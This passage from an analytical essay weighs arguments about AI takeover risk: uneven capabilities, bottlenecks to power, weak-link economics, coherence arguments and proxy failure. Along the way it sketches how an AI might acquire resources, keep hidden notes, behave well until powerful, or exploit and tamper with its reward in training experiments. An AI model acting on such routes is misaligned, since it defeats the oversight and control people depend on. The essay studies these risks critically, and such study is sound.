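| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled, but three of the ten abilities didn't improve at all. The most serious gap is in long-term memory storage, since a model that can't store new memories has to relearn its situation every time. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI with a total of 90 and a zero for memory storage would in effect have amnesia. They recommend reporting all ten scores, because the total could mislead people. The total also depends on the choice to weight the abilities equally, and someone who thought hearing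 mattered less than reasoning would get a different one.

By August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models. Other tests suggest that newer models are uneven too. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) lists GPT-6 Astra's scores as 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on complex professional tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office work. These scores are hard to compare, since 41% on a hard test can be more impressive than 98% on an easy one. But of these tests, the model scored highest on problems that are far too hard for nearly everyone, and lowest on the one closer to the office work that many people do for a living.

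### Why some skills improve faster

Recent models' abilities are uneven partly because of how companies train them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and the training makes the methods that led to correct answers more likely. This works well for mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check millions of answers. It works much less well for advice on a divorce or a plan for a new hospital, because no program can check whether the result is good, and people may not find out for years.

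Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. Models trained to reason step by step improved two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautions that progress in other skills may not have sped up.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, even though it also tests programming and is marked automatically. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained them for such conditions. If so, automatic marking isn't enough for fast progress, and companies also have to train for that kind of task. But the test has only about a year of data on older models, so the researchers could easily have missed a change.

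Ord thinks performance might level off in fields without a reliable way to rate answers, even with unlimited computing power. This ceiling would be real, but it would come from the training method, so a better way to judge answers could remove it.

### Whether unevenness makes AI safer

A plan fails if any essential part fails, so a missing skill could protect people from an AI that was brilliant in every other way. Suppose a plan to take power has ten essential parts, each requiring a different skill, and the AI has a 99% chance of succeeding at each of nine parts but only a 5% chance at the tenth. If these chances are independent, the plan has a less than 5% chance of working. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest components limit its power.

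Some evidence suggests that such weaknesses matter in practice. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved employees' leave requests indiscriminately, and lost $62,000 in four months. New shops with human managers often lose money too, but a manager that can't refuse employees' requests is unlikely to govern a country well.

An AI or its developers can often make up for a weak skill, which the multiplication doesn't account for. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers compensate for models' lack of long-term memory by giving them very long texts to work from, such as all the code for a piece of software. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this inefficient and expect it to fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. An AI could also pay a person to do what it can't, or choose a plan that doesn't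 need the missing skill.

Uneven ability can delay the danger but also make it arrive more suddenly, because this kind of protection lasts only until the AI gains the missing skill. If its chance of success at the tenth part rises from 5% to 90%, the whole plan's chance rises from under 5% to about 89%. An AI held back by a single weakness might therefore go from harmless to dangerous with one improvement, whereas an AI whose skills all improved together would probably fail at increasingly serious plans along the way, and people could learn from those failures.

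Unevenness could also be dangerous if harmful skills come before general competence. Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI able to create a pandemic or carry out cyberattacks on power grids could arrive before AGI. This already seems to be happening with hacking. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which scored 41.4% on office work, is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. The model also took over the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network. This order is unsurprising because hacking gives much quicker feedback than office work.

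The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. On a test of knowledge that could help someone make such weapons, the best model in the *Four Axis* data scored 87.5%, while experts in the field scored 60.5%. But the test is multiple-choice, so it can't measure the practical laboratory skill needed to make a pathogen.

An AI with one dangerous skill and poor judgement is mainly a threat when used by people who can supply what it lacks. Terrorists who already have a plan, money and a laboratory, for example, may need only the expertise. This risk is serious even if the AI has neither high general ability nor goals of its own. But it is different from the risk of an AI taking control by itself, and evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other.

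How much a gap in an AI's abilities protects people therefore depends on the missing skill and on the risk. Uneven ability is the biggest obstacle to gradual disempowerment, since people keep their bargaining power as long as enough important jobs need them. It gives much less protection against an AI that needs only one or two decisive advantages, unless the missing skill is something like long-term memory, which almost any plan lasting several months would require. Even then, the AI might be able to use notes instead of memory, if it could keep them where people wouldn't look.

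## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

An AI could be far better than people at every mental task and still get little done, because the obstacle is often a shortage of something other than thinking. A brilliant plan for a hospital doesn't help much if there are no nurses to hire and the government won't grant a licence. If this is true of most things that matter, a superintelligence might not be very powerful.

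The philosopher Dan Williams, in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), separates three claims that people worried about AI often make together: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. You can believe that superintelligence is coming soon and still doubt that it will change the world quickly.

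### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that AI's power matters much more than its intelligence. They attribute human power to technology rather than intelligence, because modern people can change the planet's climate with much the same brains and bodies as people had thousands of years ago.

The example shows that power can grow enormously while natural intelligence stays the same. It doesn't show that intelligence contributes little, because people had to invent the technology that gave them this power. Chimpanzees have had just as long and haven't developed anything similar. But developing the technology took people thousands of years and a great deal of cooperation, and an AI might not be able to skip all of that.

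Mueller says that arguments for AI risk assume unlimited physical power. Narayanan and Kapoor make a different criticism, since they accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They say people fear AI because they expect growing capability to lead to growing power, and growing power to lead to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone could keep a very capable AI from becoming powerful, so they try to make sure it uses its power well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from gaining that power. Companies could audit and monitor AI systems, build in automatic shutdowns, and give each system only the access it needs for its task.

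Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test an AI on unimportant work before trusting it with anything important. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Such testing is a good reason not to worry much about a powerful AI with no common sense, but it is less reassuring about an AI that behaves well only until it has enough power to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine an AI's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it.

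Their essay explicitly leaves out military AI, because much of the information is secret and armies have different incentives. This is a large omission in an argument about power, because an army that puts AI in charge of weapons gives it physical power directly. Fear of a rival could also make the army hurry.

### Slow diffusion

Even useful technology takes a long time to spread. Researchers have to invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, and people have to decide to use them. Organisations, laws and habits also have to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor think a sudden advance in AI methods would leave most of these delays in place, so they expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades.

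Electricity is their main historical example. It had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. The big gains came only when owners redesigned their factories around production lines, which also required new ways of training and managing workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor give similar evidence about AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which made it less useful as a warning.

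Dangerous tasks are also slow to learn. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned to play superhuman chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve in a similar way, since better software lets them drive in more places and collect more data. But developing them took more than two decades, because developers can't let cars learn through repeated crashes.

This is good evidence that AI's benefits will arrive more slowly than its test scores suggest. The comparison with electricity is less convincing for very advanced AI, because electricity couldn't redesign the factory or train the workers. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI a continuation of earlier technologies.

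In the keynote talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the theory as the right way to think about AI unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He also argued that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. But people like Yudkowsky expect a discontinuity, and the theory can't be evidence against one because it holds only if none occurs.

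Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the most recent statement of the view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast it has effects. They also tested whether leading AI agents could do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. This suggests that some of the delay still comes from limits in AI's abilities, which better AI could remove.

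Slow diffusion would delay gradual disempowerment, which depends on AI replacing people throughout the economy, but disempowerment could still happen over 50 years instead of ten. By contrast, an AI that tried to seize control might not need most of the economy to have adopted it. It would need access to enough computers, money and people, which a few careless organisations might provide.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

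In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes asking a more general question about intelligence, namely how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He adapts the economic idea of marginal returns to labour or capital, meaning how much a little more of either adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from hiring more pilots.

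Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Five things would limit what they could do:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories, but too few measurements to choose between them.
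- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems, such as chaotic ones, are inherently hard to predict.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments prevent or delay many things that are technically possible.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects superintelligence to have a substantial effect, but not to transform the world within days. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. One reason is that a small number of scientists make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill matters more than luck. Another is that many could have been made sooner. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the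 gene-editing tool CRISPR, but they took another 25 years to realise that it could be used for general gene editing.

Hindsight makes the CRISPR example look stronger than it is. In the 1980s there were presumably thousands of other odd facts about bacteria that might have led to something useful but didn't. A superintelligence might have known which fact to pursue, or it might have needed many of the same experiments to find out.

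The effect of a bottleneck also depends on whether it limits how long each project takes or how many projects can run at once. Suppose it takes four years to discover a drug and eight years to test it. If AI makes discovery instant, each drug still takes eight years, down from 12. But if AI also finds ten times as many good drugs, and there are enough patients and laboratories to test them all in parallel, ten times as many will arrive every year after the first eight years. The time saved on each drug therefore understates AI's effect, even though the increase takes eight years to arrive.

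Amodei expects intelligence to find more and more ways round these bottlenecks, for example by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells, although physical laws will remain absolute. A participant in a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get round the bottlenecks, but Amodei doesn't claim this. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are also a little unfair to him when they cite his prediction of a century of progress in a few years as an example of the view that superintelligence will overcome all bottlenecks. He disagrees with them mostly about how long the bottlenecks will last.

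Amodei takes the bottlenecks seriously but doesn't conclude that AI is safe. In a later essay about risk, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he uses the same definition of powerful AI and says that this level of AI worries him for civilisation as a whole. His list of bottlenecks helps to explain why these views are consistent. The speed of light and the slow growth of cells would limit a hostile AI as much as a helpful one, but a hostile AI wouldn't care about the rules for clinical trials. Amodei says that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, and that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks". Human constraints therefore limit an aligned AI more reliably than an unaligned one, even though the unaligned one needs them more.

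### The weak-link model

Economists have a mathematical version of the argument from bottlenecks. Suppose it takes you an hour to design a chair and an hour to build it, so you make one chair every two hours. Even if an AI could design chairs instantly, you would still need an hour to build each one, so faster design can at most double your output.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this idea to the whole economy. They treat tasks as "weak links", each of them essential, so that output is finite even if some tasks cost nothing. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of all costs, output rises by a factor of

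(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks. The formula assumes that nothing else changes, so it leaves out any gain from moving people to the tasks that remain. In the chair example, that is the whole gain. Designs can't replace building at all, so σ is 0 and the formula gives 1, meaning no increase. Your output doubles only because you spend the saved hour building. These are the results for some larger values of σ:

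| Tasks that AI does with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all human work (about 33%) | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.38 |
| Half of everything (50%) | 1.35 | 2.00 | 8.00 |

Jones and Tonetti think σ is about 0.3. In that case, even infinite productivity at half of all human work would make the economy less than a fifth larger. If σ were 1 or more, the same productivity would make the economy infinitely large, which is one reason to think σ is below 1.

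The table also leaves out the possibility that AI will automate more tasks every year. Jones and Tonetti include this in a larger model, where automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth is nearly 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. As in models of self-improvement, the equations stop being realistic as income approaches infinity. In the model, weak links delay very fast growth for decades, but don't prevent it if AI eventually removes all of them.

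The historical estimates are fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in the past, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between the yearly improvement in machines and that in workers falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1 for American business as a whole.

Other critics think the model leaves out what is special about AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that innovation in the model improves all tasks alike, whereas in reality anyone who could remove a bottleneck would have a strong incentive to do so. Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", whose numbers grow with investment, because the slow growth of human labour is the main limit on growth in the model. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building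 a model with them. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, on the grounds that automation will happen sooner than the economists suppose.

I think the weak-link model is right about the general pattern but doesn't help much with timing. Its predictions depend on how quickly AI learns the last few essential tasks, and the history of tractors and spreadsheets isn't a good guide to that.

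### How an AI might get what it lacks

A bottleneck limits an AI for long only if the AI can't get more of the missing input. If an AI lacks hands, it can hire people or direct robots. If it lacks workers with a particular skill, it can copy itself, as Karnofsky supposes in his argument about many copies. Money can buy many other inputs, and an AI that was good at business or theft could get money.

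Some inputs are harder to get. Ten thousand copies of an AI can't make a cell culture grow ten thousand times as fast, though they can run many cultures at once. An AI can't buy trust or legal authority directly, although it can sometimes gain them through bribery or persuasion. The copies also need chips, which people own. An AI would be most limited by the inputs that people control and know they should guard.

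Small advantages can also compound into decisive ones without any further gain in intelligence. Suppose an AI controls 0.1% of the world's wealth and reinvests everything it earns. If its wealth grows by 20% a year while the world's grows by 3%, it will own half of the world's wealth in about 41 years. If its wealth doubles every year, it will take a little over nine years. At the slower rate, people would have decades to notice and could tax the AI, break up its companies or confiscate its property. Compounding therefore works best for an AI that people don't want to stop, perhaps because it is making them rich too.

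### Building and destroying

The economists' argument works differently when the aim is to do harm. A car needs every essential part to run, so breaking any one of them is enough to stop it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, therefore thinks that weak links could slow the benefits of AI while speeding up the risks. His example is someone who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

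The best reply to people who infer safety from slow economic growth is that an AI might add only 1% to the size of the economy and still be able to cause a disaster. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) responds to a critic who thinks AI's economic effects look normal so far but its dangers, especially in hacking and biology, do not. The critic wants governments to restrict which models companies can release. The essay instead recommends making society more resilient, but discusses why governments have been reluctant to pay for this.

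However, taking control requires more than destruction. An AI that wanted to rule the world, or just to keep its own computers running without people, would need electricity, spare parts, repairs and defences. Providing these can also fail if one essential input is missing. If the AI broke the financial system, for example, it might lose its supply of chips. Attacks can also fail at any essential step.

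The asymmetry between building and destroying makes catastrophes more likely in general, but it most strongly supports worries about attacks by people who don't care what happens afterwards, or by an AI that doesn't need to survive the attack. An AI with long-term plans would have to solve the economists' problem before it could safely do without humanity, or keep enough people alive and working for it.

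### The conquistadors

Yudkowsky and Soares use the Spanish conquest of the Americas as an example of how relatively small advantages can be decisive. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. By August 1521 he had captured Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec empire, which ruled millions of people. Steel swords, horses, guns and ocean-going ships gave the Spanish great advantages, but their power was far from unlimited.

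Many historians think these advantages explain only part of what happened. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall stresses epidemics and divisions among the indigenous peoples, though he also thinks steel weapons mattered. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox then killed a large part of the city's population, including the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. When Cortés returned to besiege the city, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards but tens of thousands of local allies, many from Tlaxcala, a longstanding enemy of the Aztecs.

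Unlike historians who give technology a secondary role, Camilla Townsend considers the technology gap central to explaining the Spanish victory over the Aztecs. She argues in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that the Aztecs quickly understood that the Spanish had much better technology, and that the legend that they took the Spanish for gods is false.

If anything, the role of allies makes the analogy more worrying. Cortés didn't have to defeat millions of people with 500 men, because he could exploit existing conflicts. An AI could offer to help one country against another, or one company against its competitors, and each might reasonably think it was using the AI rather than being used by it.

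Disease weakens the analogy with the conquistadors. The Spanish didn't plan the smallpox epidemic and had no idea how the disease worked, so it helped them through luck, not skill. An AI could perhaps cause an epidemic on purpose, but then the argument depends on how hard it is to make biological weapons, and the conquistadors' success is no evidence about that.

There is also no reason to think that Cortés was more intelligent than the leaders of Tlaxcala or Tenochtitlan. The Spanish advantage came from centuries of accumulated technology and from an empire that could send more men and ships. The conquest shows that a group with better technology can defeat a much larger one, but an AI would first have to turn its intelligence into better technology. It would also begin on computers that belong to its opponents, a problem the Spanish did not have.

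Famous victories are also a biased sample. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida with much the same equipment as Cortés, and only four survived. In southern Chile, the Mapuche learned to fight Spanish cavalry and began to use horses themselves. They killed the Spanish governor in 1553, and most of their territory stayed independent until the late nineteenth century. A small advantage can be enough to win, but it often isn't, and it may not last if the other side can copy it.

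### Defenders with AI

People facing a hostile AI would probably have AI of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and doubt that an AI would be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people with AI to help them. They think AI often favours the defender. A company can search its own software for flaws and fix them before an attacker finds them, and Google has already added language models to its tools for doing this. Laboratories can also use AI to screen for dangerous genetic sequences.

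The reply works only if the defenders' AI is good enough and on their side. If the best systems all come from the same few companies and share a hidden flaw, more of them won't help. In some fields, defence is also slower than attack. A vaccine needs trials and manufacturing before it reaches billions of people, whereas a virus spreads by itself. The limit Amodei describes, the speed of the outside world, would then slow the defenders more than the attacker.

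Narayanan and Kapoor's two main claims are also in tension. If organisations take decades to make good use of new technology, then hospitals, water companies and small businesses will be slow to adopt AI for defence. Criminals don't have to consult a safety board or retrain their staff. Slow diffusion protects people from AI only if it slows attackers at least as much as defenders, and two recent cases suggest that it slows attackers less.

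Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. Waymo's cars give over half a million rides a week, but Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so the driverless miles in the analysis equal less than 0.01% of one year's driving.

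On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a section closed for construction, and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. It then stopped its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) that one of the two recalls had no fix yet.

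Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan regard self-driving cars as safer than human drivers, and resistance to them as an example of how protecting existing arrangements can hold back progress. But California's decision wasn't obviously unreasonable, since a low average crash rate doesn't show that a car can handle rare situations. Waymo's experience still supports the claim that capability isn't enough, because its cars needed permission to operate and a state government could withdraw it within days. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Cruise, a more aggressive rival with a worse safety record, fell behind partly because it lost its licence.

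This happened because Waymo is a company that can be located and has a reputation and a lot else to lose. It stopped when it was told to and also paused in places where it didn't have to, whereas an AI trying to escape control would not seek permission to operate.

Hacking spread much faster. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is at least seven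 times the earlier daily rate. Many of these breaches probably involved AI, but it isn't clear how many.

The British agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. This is evidence against the idea that an intelligent attacker can always find a way in. Most of the attackers' extra power seems to have come from doing familiar things more often.

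But the agency was judging the attacks it had seen, many of which used cheap models. The strongest models can do more, as the UK AI Security Institute found in tests on an undefended network. People were also behind the autumn attacks, so those attacks are better evidence of what AI adds to human criminals than of what an AI could do for its own purposes.

Experts have recommended strong authentication and prompt updates for many years, but many organisations still do neither. The attackers of autumn 2026 didn't need to outthink the best defenders, because so many others were weak. Whether AI gives attackers more power over the next few years will depend partly on how intelligent it becomes, but also on how quickly organisations install updates, including small companies with few IT staff.

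## Whether more capable systems pursue goals more strongly

The attackers of autumn 2026 used AI agents for goals that people had chosen. To take control by itself, an AI would need goals of its own as well as ability. A calculator is far better than people at arithmetic, but it has no goals. Most arguments for an AI takeover need a system that looks for ways to bring about some outcome, keeps doing so in new circumstances, and overcomes obstacles.

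Some proponents of arguments for AI catastrophe think that AI systems will pursue goals more strongly as they become more intelligent. If so, anyone who builds a sufficiently capable AI will get a strong optimiser, whether they want one or not. Otherwise, how strongly an AI pursues goals depends on how people train it, and some very capable systems might hardly pursue goals at all.

### The coherence argument

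Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap any fruit for one it prefers. If it starts with an apple, a trader can sell it a cherry, then a banana, then the apple again. After 100 rounds, the agent has the same apple and is £3 poorer.

Economists call this a money pump. They have also proved that an agent whose preferences obey certain rules of consistency will act as if it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and always chose the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the average weighted by probability. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems would tend to turn themselves into maximisers of this kind, and Yudkowsky has made similar arguments. Put together, they go roughly like this:

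1. An agent that breaks the rules of consistency will accept some series of trades that is bound to leave it worse off.
2. Highly capable AI will not accept such trades.
3. So highly capable AI will act as if it maximises expected utility.
4. For most goals, a maximiser has reason to gain resources and to avoid being switched off, since both help it to get what it wants.

Grace illustrates the last step with one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both could be satisfied, because everything could be a red cube. But they are rivals if either project might fail for lack of energy.

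Adam Bales disputes the argument in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023). Harris, in *Summary*, lists the claims it needs: that AI will avoid exploitation, that this means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what a maximiser will do. Bales finds a gap in the second claim. Continuity, one of the rules of expected utility maximisation, implies that you should accept a small enough chance of something terrible in return for a benefit. An AI that refused any risk of a nuclear meltdown, however small, would break this rule. It might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of a meltdown. That may be foolish, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the AI gets something it wants in return. According to Bales, nobody has found a series of trades that would guarantee a loss for such an AI.

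The gap is fairly small, since an AI could break this one rule and still pursue a goal with great determination. A more serious problem is that a capable AI may not need to avoid every possible money pump. Bales also rejects the premise that it must. People have inconsistent preferences but mostly keep their money, because they rarely meet a trader who knows which swaps to offer. AI companies will presumably fix the inconsistencies that lose them customers, but they have less reason to look for the rest.

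Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, raises the more basic objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Suppose a robot does nothing but twitch, and a utility function awards one point whenever the robot does exactly what it would have done anyway. The robot maximises this function perfectly and nobody can exploit it, but it isn't trying to do anything.

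This is much the same problem as Hanson's stone. The twitching robot's utility function fails Yudkowsky's test of predicting outcomes in advance, because you can't write it down until you know what the robot will do. But the theorem about consistent preferences doesn't include that test. The theorem constrains behaviour more if utility depends only on the state of the world at a given moment, but an AI's preferences don't have to be like that. Someone who cares about keeping promises, for example, cares about how a situation came about as well as what it is.

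Shah thinks the twitching robot could in principle be intelligent, if it contained an excellent model of the world and never acted on it. Shah agrees that nobody would want to build such a robot, but points out that this is a fact about what people want to build and doesn't follow from intelligence.

### A pressure of unknown strength

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah that consistency can make goal-directed behaviour more likely without ruling out other behaviour. Shah's objection is about logical implication, but Grace argues that the relevant question is how probable such behaviour is.

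AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives the example of a creature that is indifferent to trading a red ball for any number of blue balls between 10 and 15. A trader might sell it a red ball for 15 blue ones, buy the red ball back for 10, and repeat. If the creature notices its losses, it could decide that a red ball is worth exactly 12 blue ones. It could instead come to value the exact sequence of trades it happens to make, which would be just as consistent but seems much less likely. So creatures that become more consistent will probably look more as if they have goals.

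This seems a good answer to Shah, but it leaves open how strong the pressure is. Grace stressed this in the later list of counterarguments, and also doubted that the pressure always works. Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices that it is confused about oranges and decides that they are worth the same as pears, its preferences are still circular. Most repairs probably work better than this, but nobody knows how many an AI would make, or how quickly.

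Exact maximisation takes an impossible amount of computing, so every real agent falls short of it. Grace imagines a scale that runs from a thermostat, through a system that controls the windows as well as the heating, to one much further along that keeps your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by paying for research, changing your culture and building a mining empire. A household robot could be near the thermostat end. It might consist of a huge number of rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north", that together keep a house tidy. It would not tend to find strange new ways of tidying or to make itself more consistent.

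People have a reason to want AI that pursues goals more strongly, because an AI that can work out how to achieve an objective needs less management. But they also have a reason not to want it to pursue them too strongly, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success by unforeseen means. If strong maximisers are as dangerous as the risk arguments suggest, weaker versions should cause smaller problems that put customers off.

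Soares answered that narrow systems that don't optimise can exist but won't matter. Presumably he meant that the systems that optimise will decide what happens. That could be true if one determined AI can overpower thousands of docile ones, but the docile ones might be just as capable and might work for people who want to stop the determined one.

By late 2026, companies were selling AI agents that take an objective and work on it alone for hours. This makes Shah's objection less reassuring than it was in 2018, because developers are building AI to pursue goals even though the coherence argument failed to prove that intelligence implies having them. But customers want an agent that finishes the task and then stops, and they don't need one that would take over a power station to finish it slightly better.

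### Choosing by an imperfect score

A strong optimiser is dangerous only if it has the wrong goal, and risk arguments often hold that a slightly wrong goal is enough. This problem is called proxy failure. The damage depends on how hard the system optimises and on what kind of error the proxy contains.

Suppose you have 1,024 options and can see only a score for each, which is its true value plus an error. The true values and the errors are both normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so the errors vary as much as the true values. Choosing the option with the highest score applies 10 bits of optimisation to the score.

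Each score is the sum of a true value and an independent error, both with a standard deviation of 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 1,024 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the winner a score of about 3.25 × 1.41, or 4.6. True value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of a high score is error, and the winner's true value is about 2.3.

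A true value of 2.3 is disappointing if you believed the score, but it is much better than the zero you could expect from choosing at random, and about 70% of what you would get if you could see the true values. Choosing from a million options, or about 20 bits, raises the winner's score to about 6.9 and its true value to about 3.4. The score now overstates the true value by more, but with this kind of error, optimising harder always improves the true value of the winner.

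The result changes if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous values are much less rare than under a bell curve. Wealth has a heavy tail, but human height doesn't, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. Suppose the chance that an error is larger than x is 1/x, for any x above 1. Among 1,024 options, the largest error will typically be over 1,000, while nearly all the true values lie between −3 and 3. The option with the largest error therefore wins, and its true value is about average.

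These are the approximate average true values of the winner under each kind of error:

| Number of options | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.02 |
| 1,024 | 2.30 | 0.002 |

With the heavy tail, having more than a handful of options makes the result worse, and by 1,024 the gain has almost gone.

Even then the winner is no worse than a random choice, because the errors in this example are unrelated to true value. A disaster requires something more, such as high scores that come at the expense of what people want. An AI running a factory to maximise output, for example, might score highest by using all the local water. The number of bits at which a flawed goal becomes dangerous therefore depends on the flaw. A modest amount of optimisation may be enough, though some flawed goals never become dangerous.

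Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the first scaling laws for proxy failure in 2022. They used one large model in place of human judges, trained smaller models to imitate its ratings, and then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller ones. The imitation's rating kept rising, but the large model's rating typically rose, reached a peak and fell. For the method of picking the best of many answers, the large model's rating followed

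R = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the optimisation has moved the answers from where they started, and α and β depend on the imitation. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. Bigger imitations held up better, so a better measure can take more optimisation before it fails.

In 2024 Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso linked this to the distribution of the errors. A common safeguard penalises a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They proved that if the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high score despite this penalty while being no more useful than when it started. The errors in the real scoring models they tested looked light-tailed. This is mildly good news about those models, but a score that comes from a computer program or a company's profits might have heavy-tailed errors.

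When a program has a loophole, one trick can produce a perfect score without any useful work. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports experiments with four games that each contained a loophole. The loopholes included a poor measure of success and a way for the model to tamper with its own reward. The models often learned to exploit them without being told to. The experiments show that reinforcement learning finds loopholes that people have left open, but they don't show how many loopholes people leave in the training of leading models, or whether a model that exploits one would do anything worse than cheat.

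### The most face-like face

Grace doubts that the errors in an AI's values would be as bad as proponents fear. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out a single part, such as our dislike of boredom, could lead to a future that repeats one pleasant moment forever. Grace replied that faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks terrible, yet AI systems that learn from photographs produce faces that nearly always look normal. If an AI learned human values that well, it might carry them out better than people do.

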